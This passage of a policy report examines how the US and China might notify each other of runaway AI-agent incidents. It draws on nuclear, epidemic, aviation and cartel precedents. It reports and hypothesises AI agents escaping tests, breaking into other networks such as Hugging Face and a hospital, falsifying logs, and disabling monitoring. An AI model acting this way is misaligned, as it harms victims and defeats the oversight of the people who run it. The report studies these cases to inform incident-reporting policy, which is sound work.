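That November the computing company Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free component that many programs use to log their activity. An attacker could take over a computer by getting a program on it to log a specially written line of text. On 24 November Alibaba Cloud reported the flaw to the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit that maintains Log4j, so that its volunteers could prepare a fix. The ministry said it learned of the flaw from another organisation on 9 December, as the flaw was becoming public. Later that month the ministry suspended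 Alibaba Cloud for six months from a partnership for sharing information on cyber threats.

Alibaba Cloud said it had followed normal industry practice and had not at first understood how serious the flaw was. Telling Apache was lawful, because Apache maintained the product. The two-day deadline may not have applied, since Log4j was not Alibaba's own product. The ministry complained that Alibaba Cloud had not told it promptly, and other Chinese companies could reasonably conclude that they should tell the state no later than they tell a foreign partner.

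Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rules had probably led Chinese hackers to use more previously unknown flaws. The timing is consistent with that but doesn't prove it. American agencies also keep some of the flaws they find secret, after formally reviewing whether to tell the maker. But no equivalent rule requires American companies to report every flaw in their products to the government before fixing it.

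Suppose a Chinese developer's agent broke into an American company through an unknown flaw in a third firm's software. The law would let the developer describe the flaw to the software's maker but not to the victim, and the developer would have good reason to tell the ministry at once. If Beijing then used the incident channel, Washington would wonder what Chinese agencies had done with the flaw in the meantime. If Beijing stayed silent, the law would have stopped the developer from giving the victim the most useful part of a warning, a description of the flaw.

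### What a report could provoke

Export controls are Beijing's most immediate worry. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". The US rules of 16 November on remote access to chips give them a concrete reason for suspicion. Think tanks had estimated that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power by renting data centres abroad, and another 7% from smuggled chips, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. To report an incident candidly, China might have to disclose where the agent was running. If it was on rented American chips in a third country, US officials would learn where to enforce the new rules.

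A report might also invite sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that if a state seemed close to dominating through AI, its rivals would sabotage its AI projects with cyberattacks or, if necessary, physically attack its data centres. They call this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction". A government that expects such attacks might fear that reporting a runaway system would make the data centre running it a target. But a rival that discovers the system on its own, without knowing whether anyone has stopped it, has more reason to attack than one that has received proof of the shutdown.

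An accident with a military system raises the problem the Soviet Union faced at Sverdlovsk, where an honest account would have exposed a weapons programme. The Shenzhen understanding may have added another reason to stay silent, because reporting that a military agent had taken a major action without human approval would now mean admitting to a breach of what the two presidents agreed. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments have not said which operations count as major or how they would monitor compliance. A government could use that vagueness to convince itself it had nothing to report.

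Formal race models suggest that what a rival learns matters most when the race is close. According to The Straits Times, Chan thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve AI talks. That freedom could disappear if China caught up, because a public failure that forced an American developer to pause might then put China ahead.

Domestic politics gives the Trump administration another reason for silence. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, wrote in November that Congress must "rein in frontier AI labs" and urgently pause advanced development. Trump opposes rules that would "stifle" the technology, VOA reported. An alert to Beijing about a runaway American AI agent would probably reach Congress and support Ansari's case. A government that wants regulation has a reason to disclose incidents, as Australia's had after the Medicare breach. Xi would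 not want an embarrassing failure before the party leadership congress in 2027, but he would want a sudden crisis with Washington even less.

### Why the sender gains from speaking first

A government's strongest selfish reason to warn a rival is that a break-in by an AI agent can look like an attack by the state the agent came from. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, wrote that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway". The agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report relayed by VOA. An investigator who found falsified logs in a Chinese ministry would probably suspect American spies before suspecting a badly designed test.

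A warning is most convincing before the victim has traced the intrusion, because a real attacker would give up the advantage of surprise by sending it. Once the victim has found the source, a real attacker can also claim the intrusion was an accident. The sender then needs evidence that is hard to fake, such as logs the victim can compare with its own records. If the agent is still running, shutting it down while the victim watches would also help.

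A government can also report a company's accident without accepting the blame for it. Bessent said in September that OpenAI's management, not a swarm of agents, was responsible for the Hugging Face attack. Washington could likewise tell Beijing that a company was responsible for an agent loose on Chinese servers. China would find it harder to make this argument to Washington because Chinese authorities have wide powers over their technology companies. Neither government could make it if the company was working for the military.

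The United States might have to send most of the early warnings. By September, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all reported cases of their agents breaking into other companies' systems during tests, according to LB.ua. The arrangement could therefore look one-sided to Americans, who would disclose more than they learned. But these cases also mean that unexplained break-ins are likely to come from American companies, so the United States has more to gain from a trusted way of saying that one was an accident. Over time both sides would build a record of cases, which 玉渊谭天 argued is necessary for learning how the risks develop.

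### A hospital network goes down

Chan gives the example of an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Suppose a company in state A is testing an agent meant to find spare computing power on the company's own machines. The agent gets onto the internet, enters a hospital network in state B and changes the administrators' passwords to keep its access. Doctors lose their patients' records, and ambulances have to go elsewhere.

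Two hours later, the company's engineers have noticed unusual traffic and switched the agent off. They can see that it reached some addresses in B, but not who uses them. A's government knows this only if the company has told it, which domestic law may not yet require. Even then, officials cannot tell whether the agent did any damage or whether a human intruder was directing it.

Telling B at this point would embarrass A somewhat and reveal that the company has an agent capable of escaping a test. It would not reveal the method, because A doesn't know it. A could send B the addresses and times and advise B to reset the passwords. It could also say that the company had stopped the agent and that, so far as officials knew, A's government had not sent it. This message might get the hospital working again the same evening, and it would reach B's ministers while they were still asking who had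 attacked them.

After two days, A knows that the addresses belong to a hospital and that a patient died in a diverted ambulance. Engineers have found that the agent got in through a previously unknown flaw in the hospital's software. The intelligence service wants to keep the flaw for its own use, the trade ministry fears export controls, and the company's lawyers want to wait until someone establishes whether the detour caused the death. Meanwhile, B has traced the intrusion to A, and B's politicians are calling for retaliation.

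If A reports now, it must admit that it may have played a part in a death, that the agent is more capable than B had realised, and that it stayed silent for two days. B will also find the admission harder to believe after the delay. But reporting could still prevent retaliation, and every other hospital with the same software, including those in A, remains exposed.

After two weeks, A has an almost complete account of the incident. B has rebuilt the network from backups and imposed sanctions on the company. Reporting the incident can no longer help the patients, but it could get the flaw fixed elsewhere and correct the belief that A's government ordered the attack. If A reported now, the officials who advised waiting would have to explain why, so they have a personal reason to keep advising it.

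As A learned more, a warning became less useful and had greater downsides for A, so the notification threshold matters a great deal. Chan expects the two sides to concentrate on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm. Under that threshold, A could stay silent at two hours because it didn't know the addresses belonged to a hospital. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA that one likely trigger is an autonomous agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. That trigger would require A to call at once, but it would also produce many reports of trivial break-ins.

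### What specialists expect

Few specialists expect the channel to lead to a treaty. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that US–China relations allow, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. He still thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks of advanced AI and build some confidence between them. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University calls a conversation about how each country sees those risks "the low-hanging fruit", and Melanie Sisson of Brookings thinks even a modest agreement could support later cooperation.

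Triolo sets more practical conditions. Each government would first need a domestic system that requires its major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other and probably assign technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutes. So far the most senior people involved have been trade and finance officials. They can commit their governments, but the channel also needs people available at any hour who can recognise a list of network addresses and find the owner, such as a hospital. Sisson wants any incident affecting nuclear command and control to reach both leaders quickly, and they would need advisers able to explain it.

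US and Chinese defence officials held talks on crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and another group met in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe military encounters. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, said the emphasis on working-level contacts suggested an effort to make stability last beyond the two leaders' personal diplomacy, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. But The Korea Times reported that work on a promised memorandum on preventing accidents was moving slowly because American officials disagreed about it.

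Political disputes can also interrupt an agreed hotline. In August 2022, Beijing suspended one with the United States after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023 but used it little afterwards, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. The AI channel grew out of trade talks, and the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, so a quarrel over chips could interrupt it too. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful when tension is high if both sides can protect the sensitive information they send through it.

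## Detection by outsiders

A government deciding whether to warn a rival through the US–China incident channel has to consider whether the rival will find out anyway. Silence becomes less attractive as the chance of discovery rises, and in the illustrative arithmetic on races and cover-ups, reporting became worthwhile once that chance reached 25%. But discovery requires someone outside the country to notice the event, prove where it came from and be willing to say so. If the chance of noticing is 90%, and the chances of proof and of publication are then 50% each, the overall chance is 22.5%, and the government still does slightly better by keeping quiet.

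### The ruthenium cloud of 2017

On 2 October 2017, a laboratory in Milan alerted colleagues abroad through the Ring of Five that it had found ruthenium-106 in the air. This radioactive metal is produced by nuclear fission and is not normally detected in air. Scientists from five northern European countries set up the Ring of Five as an informal network in the 1980s, and it now links laboratories in 22 countries. Czech, Austrian and Norwegian laboratories reported the same finding that day. They could share it without waiting for governments because the network connects scientists directly.

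Masson, Steinhauser and colleagues (2019), in *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium*, compiled more than 1,100 measurements of ruthenium in the air. The table gives the highest reading from each of nine countries, in thousandths of a becquerel (one radioactive decay per second) per cubic metre:

| Station | Reading | Sampling period |
|---|---|---|
| Argayash, Russia | 46 | 26 September–1 October |
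| Odessa, Ukraine | 45 | 28–30 September |
| Zimnicea, Romania | 176 | 30 September |
| Kozloduy, Bulgaria | 59 | 29 September–2 October |
| Prague, Czech Republic | 58 | 1–2 October |
| Vienna, Austria | 42 | 2–3 October |
| Stockholm, Sweden | 15 | 1–3 October |
| Udine, Italy | 54 | 3 October |
| Nice, France | 0.05 | 2–9 October |

None of these levels endangered anyone. Stations across Romania's 600-kilometre width detected the cloud at the same time, so it must have come from far enough away to spread that wide, even though the Romanian reading made Romania look like the source. The cloud reached the eastern stations first and then moved west. Romania's readings were high partly because its stations sampled for hours at a time, whereas a station that changes its filter weekly keeps drawing clean air through it after the cloud has passed, which dilutes the result. After Masson and colleagues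 converted every reading to a seven-day basis, levels were similar from the Urals to south-central Europe.

A weather model run backwards from Zimnicea indicated that some of the air that arrived on 30 September had passed close to Mayak, the site of the 1957 explosion, on 25 or 26 September. Only two of the calculated paths came very near the plant, so the result suggests that Mayak was the source but doesn't prove it.

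A damaged reactor would have released many other radioactive substances, but the filters contained none in unusual amounts. They did contain traces of ruthenium-103, which decays much faster than ruthenium-106. From the ratio of the two, Masson and colleagues calculated that the fuel had left its reactor only about 1.5 to 2 years earlier. Plants that extract materials from used fuel usually wait at least four years, according to Physics Today's *Widespread radioactive plume in 2017 likely came from Russia* (2019). But Mayak had agreed to make an unusually powerful and compact source of radioactive cerium for a physics experiment in Italy, and using fresher fuel was the most practical way to meet the specification. In December 2017, the project's leaders told collaborators that "unexpected problems" had occurred at Mayak, and the customers cancelled the experiment two months later.

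*Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release* (Hopp, Zok and colleagues, 2020) compared a Vienna air filter from the days of the cloud with four from other periods between 2015 and 2018. The extra ruthenium matched used fuel from a Russian type of civilian power reactor, not fuel used to make plutonium for weapons. Mayak routinely reprocesses the civilian fuel.

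The soil evidence is weaker. Most of the largest recorded deposits were within 20 kilometres of Mayak, but people take more measurements around a nuclear plant than elsewhere. When a French campaign group tested eight soil samples from the area, only one contained an abnormal amount. Masson and colleagues were confident that the release came from the southern Urals but wrote only that it was "possibly" from Mayak.

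### Russia's denials

The IAEA asked 43 countries on 7 October whether they knew of a source of the ruthenium, and none declared one. Two days later, regional authorities in the Urals ruled out a release there. Mayak's statement, Rosatom's *FSUE Mayak Production Association is not the source of the exceeded content*, argued that an accident during reprocessing would have released dozens of other substances, and that the plant had not separated ruthenium from used fuel for years. The first argument is flawed because part of the ruthenium turns into a gas during reprocessing and can escape without the other substances.

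Russia's weather service, Roshydromet, undermined the denials in November by confirming "extremely high contamination" in the southern Urals. DW reported in *Radioactivity source narrowed down* that the level at Argayash was 986 times that of the previous month, although the earlier level was almost zero. Germany's radiation protection office (BfS) said in *Release of ruthenium-106 in the southern Ural Mountains* that the Russian data supported its own calculation of where the cloud had started. Russian officials next suggested that a satellite with a ruthenium battery had burned up in the atmosphere. In that case, stations on mountains should have measured more than those below them, but a station on an Austrian peak measured less than a twentieth of the level in the nearest low-lying city.

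A commission convened by the Russian Academy of Sciences met twice in 2018. A French member told Physics Today that all the foreign members placed the source in the Mayak region but the Russian members disagreed, so the commission reached no clear conclusion. He thought the accident probably deserved a 4 or 5 on the IAEA's seven-point scale, but the agency does not rate an accident until the state where it happened reports it. By June 2020 no country had taken responsibility.

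Outsiders were certain to notice this release and came close to proving its origin, yet Russia still denied it. Russia faced little penalty for the denial, since nobody abroad was hurt and no government imposed sanctions. It may not have had a legal duty to report, because the nuclear convention covers only releases that could matter for radiation safety in another country. Detection makes a cover-up more likely to fail, but it does little to deter one if failure carries no penalty.

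### Nyonoksa and the silent stations

On 8 August 2019 an explosion near Nyonoksa, a missile test site on Russia's White Sea coast, killed five nuclear specialists. The Defence Ministry said that a liquid-fuelled engine had exploded and that radiation was normal. The nearby city of Severodvinsk had posted online that its meters recorded a brief rise in radiation, but removed the post that evening, according to Krzyzaniak (2019).

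Russia has seven radiation stations in a worldwide network that monitors for secret nuclear tests. The network belongs to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna. The CTBTO pays for the Russian stations, but Russia's Defence Ministry runs them (Bushuev and Lasica, *What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?*, 2019). Two of them, at Dubna and Kirov, went offline on 10 August. A CTBTO simulation showed the plume from the blast reaching them on 10 and 11 August (Dawn, *Global network's nuclear sensors went offline after mystery blast*, 2019). Three more stations stopped sending data on 13 August.

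Russian officials first blamed technical problems. Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, later said that sharing the data was "entirely voluntary", VOA reported. Pollack's *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures* (2019) cites a colleague's calculation that five stations were extraordinarily unlikely to fail independently within days of each other. This makes coincidence implausible but does not rule out a fault in a shared network, which is roughly what Russia claimed. One of the five, Bilibino, was also outside the simulated plume's area, according to The Moscow Times (2019), and by 20 August it and another station were sending their missing data. Even so, the timing and Ryabkov's change of argument make a deliberate shutdown the likelier explanation. Thomas DiNanno, a US State Department official, accused Russia of shutting the stations down deliberately, according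 to Business Insider.

The motive was probably the same as at Sverdlovsk, to protect a weapons programme. An expert can identify the sort of device that released radioactive substances by analysing their mix in the air. According to *U.S. Reveals Assessment of Russian Explosion* (Bugos, 2019), DiNanno said in October that a nuclear reaction had occurred while Russia was recovering a nuclear-powered cruise missile from the seabed. He did not consider the radiation cloud dangerous.

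Cutting off the data drew attention to the accident. "Making guilty parties act guilty is an under-appreciated aspect of verification", wrote Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control researcher. Lewis also thought the sensor network was too dense for one country to hide an event by withholding data, but the Nyonoksa accident gives that claim little support. The simulated plume stayed almost entirely over Russia. A Norwegian station near the border detected some radioactive iodine, as it does six to eight times a year, but the iodine could not be linked to the explosion. The best public evidence of a reactor came from Roshydromet, which published a list of four fission products on 26 August. In 2017, by contrast, the cloud crossed dozens of stations that Russia did not control.

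### Rumours of outbreaks

Outsiders often detect epidemics by reading the news. ProMED, run by the International Society for Infectious Diseases, circulates reports from doctors, newspapers and officials. The Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN), a Canadian government service, scans the world's media for signs of outbreaks. HealthMap searches online sources every hour in 15 languages and puts what it finds on a public map.

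The International Health Regulations of 2005 gave WHO the power to act on such reports. Under Articles 9 and 10, it can assess information from unofficial sources and ask the state concerned to verify it. If the state declines to cooperate, WHO can tell other governments what it knows when the risk is serious enough. A health ministry can no longer prevent WHO from acting on an outbreak just by not reporting it. But WHO still depends on the ministry to answer truthfully, and in mid-January 2020 Chinese officials told WHO that the risk from the Wuhan outbreak was low.

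Bahk, Scales and colleagues (2015), in *Comparing timeliness, content, and disease severity*, took 111 outbreaks from the second half of 2012 and compared the first official report of each with the first unofficial one on HealthMap. The unofficial report came first in 70% of cases, and the median official report followed 1.26 days later. Both reports contained the same information in 61% of the outbreaks, while the official one contained more in 22% and less in 17%. When the official report contained more, it was a median of 6.78 days behind, which suggests that officials were often waiting for laboratory results or a fuller count. In 27% of the outbreaks, though, officials took between 1 and 51 days longer to publish the same information.

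Earlier studies had found official reports lagging by 16, 10 and 4 days, so governments may have become faster as unofficial sources multiplied. But the studies covered different diseases and official sources, and Bahk and colleagues counted only official bodies that published online in a form HealthMap could read. They also found no significant sign that governments were slower to report severe diseases. They took this as evidence of openness, which is too generous because they started from outbreaks that officials had announced and so left out any that a ministry had hidden. Three of the five researchers also worked for a company that was commercialising some of the research.

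In the sample, HealthMap's official feed contained 170 outbreaks, and the unofficial sources had picked up only 111 of them. Anyone relying on unofficial reports alone would have missed about a third.

### Who could notice an AI incident

AI has no equivalent of a network of air filters, but several groups could supply outside evidence:

| Who might notice | What they can see | What they would probably miss |
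|---|---|---|
| Victims | Logins, commands and copied files on their own machines | Intrusions that look like ordinary use |
| Cloud and platform providers | Accounts, rented computers and odd traffic across many customers | Activity on a developer's own servers |
| National cyber agencies | Similar break-ins at several organisations | Cases that victims have not noticed or reported |
| Outside evaluators inside companies | Test results and any internal logs they may read | Uses of the model they were not asked to examine |
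| Whistleblowers | Internal messages and decisions | Work in other teams |

Victims' logs do not always lead them to discover an attack. Hugging Face found the July 2026 attack itself, but Services Australia missed the breach of its Medicare portal. Hugging Face is a technology company, whereas Services Australia was running an old system, so a developer's chance of being caught depends partly on whose computers its agent enters.

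Cloud providers and cyber agencies can compare cases that look trivial on their own. If the security teams at the organisations OpenAI's agents broke into had exchanged suspicious log entries, as the Ring of Five laboratories exchange readings, they might have seen the pattern before OpenAI disclosed it. A cloud provider may hesitate to take part if the developer is one of its largest customers.

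Evaluators and whistleblowers can learn of incidents that are never visible outside the company. Outside testers such as Britain's AI Security Institute find incidents, but they work with the developer's permission, and a confidentiality agreement may stop them from publishing. They are also more likely to inform the developer's own government than a foreign one. A whistleblower can tell anyone, as the surgeon Jiang Yanyong did when he revealed that Beijing was underreporting SARS cases, but may have little proof beyond a few documents.

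An AI agent that breaks into a foreign network, posts on a public website or spends money leaves a record on someone else's computers. A model used internally may leave no evidence abroad if it deceives its developers, sabotages their research or disables the monitoring on their servers. The theft of a model's weights may also leave no public trace, because the thief has as much reason to hide it as the developer. These events resemble the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak, where almost all the evidence stayed inside the country until Russia let investigators in.

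### Proving that an AI agent did it

A log of an intrusion does not show that an AI agent carried it out. Thousands of commands entered faster than a person could type them point to automation, but criminals have used automated tools for decades. An agent with a stolen password can look like an employee, and the network address it connects from may belong to a rented server in a third country.

Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but OpenAI worked out whose agent it was. A victim that identifies the model still needs to know whether the agent exceeded its task or a customer ordered the attack, and usually only the developer's records can settle that. If the developer refuses to open them, its government can blame criminals indefinitely, much as Russia blamed a satellite for the radioactive ruthenium detected over Europe in 2017.

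Digital evidence is also easier to falsify than physical evidence. The agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to falsify logs, whereas nobody at Mayak could alter the ruthenium in an air filter in Vienna. Storing copies of logs where an intruder cannot reach them would help. Keeping logs from months without incidents would also help, because investigators need a baseline for comparison. Hopp and colleagues could recognise the abnormal filter only by comparing it with others from the same station.

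### Finders who keep quiet

Finally, outsiders who find evidence may not want to reveal it. The CIA withheld reports on Kyshtym for years, citing the need to protect its sources. Krzyzaniak records that US intelligence had concluded in a report by 29 August 2019 that the Nyonoksa explosion happened during the recovery of a missile. DiNanno did not say so officially until six weeks later. Officials may have spent that time checking the finding or deciding how much they could say without revealing how they knew.

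The problem would be worse for AI incidents. Suppose an American agency learns of a runaway Chinese AI agent because it has secretly broken into the developer's network. Publishing the logs would prove the incident happened, but it would also end the agency's access. If the agency publishes only the accusation, Beijing can deny it. Companies also have reasons to keep quiet about break-ins, since announcing one may lose them customers.

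A government that suspects a rival is watching may report an incident because it cannot be sure the rival will stay quiet. The rival can also tell the government privately that it knows, which gives the government a chance to come forward without anyone having to publish evidence. Or the rival can point others to evidence they can find themselves. For example, an agency that detected an incident China was hiding could tell several hospitals which log entries to look for. The hospitals could then publish their own findings, and Beijing would learn much less about how the agency knew.

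## Leniency, confidentiality and protection from punishment

Detection by outsiders makes silence riskier, but it doesn't reduce the consequences of reporting. Leniency, meaning reduced or waived punishment for those who report their own violation, does reduce them, as does a promise to keep the reporter's name secret. Regulators have made such offers to pilots, price-fixing companies and polluters for decades. States have rarely received similar offers, though South Korea received something close to one in 2004.

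### How pilots report their mistakes

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident at the same place. They told their company's internal reporting programme, which warned other United pilots. But no system existed for passing the warning to other airlines, according to *ASRS*, NASA's account of the reporting system that followed. TWA's pilots never received the warning, just as Soviet reactor managers never heard the real causes of the Leningrad accident.

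The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a national reporting programme in April 1975. Most aviation organisations opposed it because the FAA could punish the people who were supposed to report their mistakes to it. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) recounts that pilots and airlines had also helped with an earlier FAA study of near-collisions and believed that the agency had manipulated or omitted their data. The FAA therefore asked NASA, a research agency with no power over airlines, to receive the reports instead. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

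It is an example of non-punitive reporting, in which an honest report of an error is not used to punish the reporter. Under the current rules, set out in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), a report goes through these steps:

- NASA checks whether it describes a crime or an accident. If it does, NASA sends it to the FAA and to the Justice Department or the accident investigators, with the name still attached.
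- For any other report, NASA stamps the strip bearing the reporter's name and returns it as a receipt, without keeping a copy.
- NASA deletes everything else that could identify the people involved, then quickly passes on any urgent hazard.

The FAA promises not to ask for the names or use these reports to punish anyone. If it learns of the same mistake from another source, such as a controller who saw it, it can still record a violation, but it waives the fine or licence suspension if four conditions are met. The violation must have been unintentional. It must not have involved a crime, an accident or a sign that the person is unqualified. The FAA must have found no other violation by that person in the previous five years. The person must also be able to prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

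### The dispute over immunity

The original protection was broader. One timely report shielded everyone involved in an incident, and the FAA dropped its investigation once it learned that a report existed. In 1979 the FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, tried to abolish the waiver while keeping reporters anonymous. He argued that protection from self-incrimination should not mean freedom from accountability. He said the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, and that the waiver had blocked another 116. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have come close to a violation.

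His critics answered that the FAA had caused much of the problem itself. John Burton, the congressman who oversaw the agency, found that the FAA had lost about 28% of the blocked cases by not asking NASA within the 45 days allowed. NASA was also receiving more than 5,000 reports a year, though the system's designers had expected 2,000. Some reports had led to quick repairs, including a new surface for a runway that became dangerously slippery in the rain.

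The two sides compromised on a waiver that covers only the person who files the report, and the FAA now continues to investigate. NASA had processed 500,000 reports by 2001 and more than 2 million by 2023, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025). The system therefore survived without blanket immunity, though nobody knows how many more reports the old waiver would have brought in.

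These totals do not measure how many accidents were prevented, and NASA warns that voluntary reports are not a representative sample of what happens in the air. NASA also runs a similar system for American railways, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some of those left because they thought it was ineffective.

### Cartels and the race to confess

Unlike pilots, members of a cartel, a group of companies that secretly fix prices, have a reason to confess because another member may confess first. The US Justice Department has used this since August 1993. Under the department's *Key Aspects of Revised U.S. Antitrust Division Corporate Leniency Program*, a company that reports a cartel before an investigation begins automatically escapes prosecution if it meets six conditions. For example, the department must not have heard about the cartel from anyone else, and the company must have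 stopped taking part promptly and must confess fully. *The Antitrust Division's Corporate Leniency Policy* (1999), a speech by a department official, opens with a magazine's summary of the offer: "But hurry! Only one conspirator per cartel." The protection also covers employees who cooperate, so a manager who knows about the cartel can help the company confess without risking prison.

Suppose that staying in a cartel is worth 1 to each of two companies, after allowing for the risk that investigators find it unaided. A company that confesses first gives up that gain but pays no fine, while a company whose partner confesses first is fined 10. If both confess, each has an even chance of being first and so loses 5 on average. A company that is sure its partner will stay silent does the same, because 1 is better than 0. But if it thinks its partner will confess with probability *q*, silence is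 worth (1 − *q*) − 10*q* and confession is worth −5*q*, so confession is better once *q* exceeds one in six. A leniency policy can therefore break up a cartel by making its members slightly suspicious of each other.

Researchers cannot easily tell whether leniency reduces the number of cartels, because they see only the ones that authorities catch. More discoveries after a new policy could mean that enforcement has improved or that more companies are fixing prices. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, dealt with this by modelling how the number of discoveries should change over time, then testing the predictions on every US cartel case that prosecutors filed over 20 years.

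A jump in cartel discoveries after leniency is introduced is a sign of better detection, and a later fall below the starting level is a sign of deterrence. Imagine 100 active cartels, with 10 new ones forming and investigators catching 10% of the total each year, so that discoveries are steady at 10. If leniency doubles the detection rate, discoveries jump to 20, then fall as the stock of cartels shrinks. They settle back at 10 if companies keep forming cartels at the old rate, or at 5 if leniency also halves the number of new cartels.

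Cartel discoveries rose after the 1993 reform and then fell, a pattern Miller concluded was consistent with both better detection and better deterrence. But the study compares only one country before and after the reform. The fall could also mean that the surviving cartels had become better at hiding, or that prosecutors had moved to fewer and larger cases. In a study published the same year, Steffen Brenner found no comparable increase in cartels detected under the first European leniency programme.

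### Polluters that report themselves

The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in 1994 that leniency can work even for a lone offender, such as a company that pollutes a river and may have no accomplice to fear, if the regulator sets the right fine for those who confess. Suppose a company that hides a spill has a 20% chance of being caught and fined 50, so its expected fine is 10. If the fine for companies that report themselves is only 9, the company reports. It still expects to pay almost as much for carelessness as before, so deterrence hardly changes, and inspectors can concentrate on companies that have not come forward.

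Reporting has to cost a company less when the company is less likely to be caught. If the chance of being caught is only 5%, hiding the spill costs an average of 2.5, and a company will not pay 9 to report it. Reporting also costs the company money beyond the fine, through lost customers and lawsuits. If those losses come to 6, the company stays silent even if the regulator waives the whole fine. It might report if confidentiality reduced them to 2. Leniency therefore works best when detection is likely, and confidentiality may matter more than the size of the fine when it is not.

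The US Environmental Protection Agency adopted a policy of this kind in 1995. The agency waives the punitive part of a fine when a company finds, promptly discloses and corrects its own violation, but it can still recover any money the company saved by breaking the rules. *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, a 2004 study by Alexander Pfaff and Chris William Sanchirico, compared the violations that companies disclosed under the policy with those that the agency found through ordinary enforcement. The typical disclosed violation was relatively minor.

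Companies may have confessed to small violations and hidden large ones, but the finding does not prove it. The policy excludes violations that caused serious harm, and inspectors probably look for serious cases first, so the violations companies reported would be less serious than those inspectors found even if every company were honest. Still, the result is a reason not to judge a scheme by how many reports it attracts. An AI regulator could receive hundreds of reports of chatbots giving bad advice and none of an agent that escaped from a test.

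### South Korea's undeclared nuclear experiments

In August 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that scientists at a state research institute had used lasers to enrich about 200 milligrams of uranium in 2000. Some of the uranium was close to weapons grade. South Korea also acknowledged that researchers had separated a tiny amount of plutonium in 1982. It should have declared both experiments when they happened. The government said the scientists had carried out the enrichment without its knowledge.

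The agency's statute requires its 35-country board to report a state to the United Nations Security Council if it finds that state in non-compliance with its nuclear obligations. In November the board called South Korea's failure to report a matter of "serious concern" but did not find the country in non-compliance, and the case never went to the Council. The board noted that the quantities were small and that nothing suggested the experiments had continued, and it welcomed South Korea's cooperation.

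South Korea had less choice about confessing than the apparent leniency it received suggests. An agreement that took effect in February 2004 required it to declare more of its nuclear research and gave inspectors wider access. Inspectors had also found traces of plutonium at an old research reactor in Seoul some years earlier and were asking about them. South Korea came forward when discovery was becoming likely, much as a cartel member does when it suspects it is about to be caught.

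No one had promised South Korea lenient treatment either. The board made its decision three months after the disclosure, and South Korea's alliance with the United States may have influenced that decision as much as its candour did. The board did report Iran to the Security Council in 2006, after an exile group had exposed a secret enrichment plant, but Iran's programme was far larger. Pierre Goldschmidt, who had run the IAEA's inspections, later criticised the decision on South Korea as a bad precedent. If the board excuses a friendly state's violation, other states can demand the same treatment. A state with fewer friends could also conclude that confessing would not protect it.

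### Whether leniency would work for AI companies

Cartel leniency depends on accomplices, and an AI accident may have none. In the example of the two companies, a developer that alone knows what its agent did has a *q* of zero, so it keeps quiet. But few developers can be sure they are the only ones who know. Employees, cloud providers and victims may each hold part of the evidence, and a regulator could create a race by offering leniency only to a company that comes forward before any of them do.

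The exact American rule would fit AI badly, though, because it requires that nobody else has already reported the event. Hugging Face announced the July attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible, so OpenAI could have been denied leniency even though it admitted responsibility a day after finding out. A fairer rule would grant leniency to a company that identified itself as responsible before anyone else did. OpenAI would have qualified in the Hugging Face case but not in the German wiki case, because Reuters revealed that story first.

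The aviation model has a different limitation, since it excludes accidents and crimes. Getting into a government's computers without permission, as an agent might, would probably be a crime if a person did it deliberately, and Australia considered involving the police over the Medicare breach. A faithful copy of ASRS would therefore exclude the most serious AI incidents. The model is better suited to near misses, such as a test in which an agent tried and failed to disable its monitoring. Near misses are also far more common. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that they outnumber harmful events in hospitals by up to 300 to one.

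Removing names would also protect AI companies less than it protects airlines. When NASA took over, the aviation industry insisted that the database should not identify airlines or aircraft models. Thousands of pilots could have made any given mistake, but only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, so a competitor might be able to guess whose agent was involved from a description of what it did. Wei and Heim doubt for other reasons that the aviation model would transfer to AI. AI developers compete intensely and have been reluctant to share technical data. Unions also help run some of the FAA's other reporting programmes, and AI developers' staff have almost none.

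### Proposals for confidential reports and safe harbours

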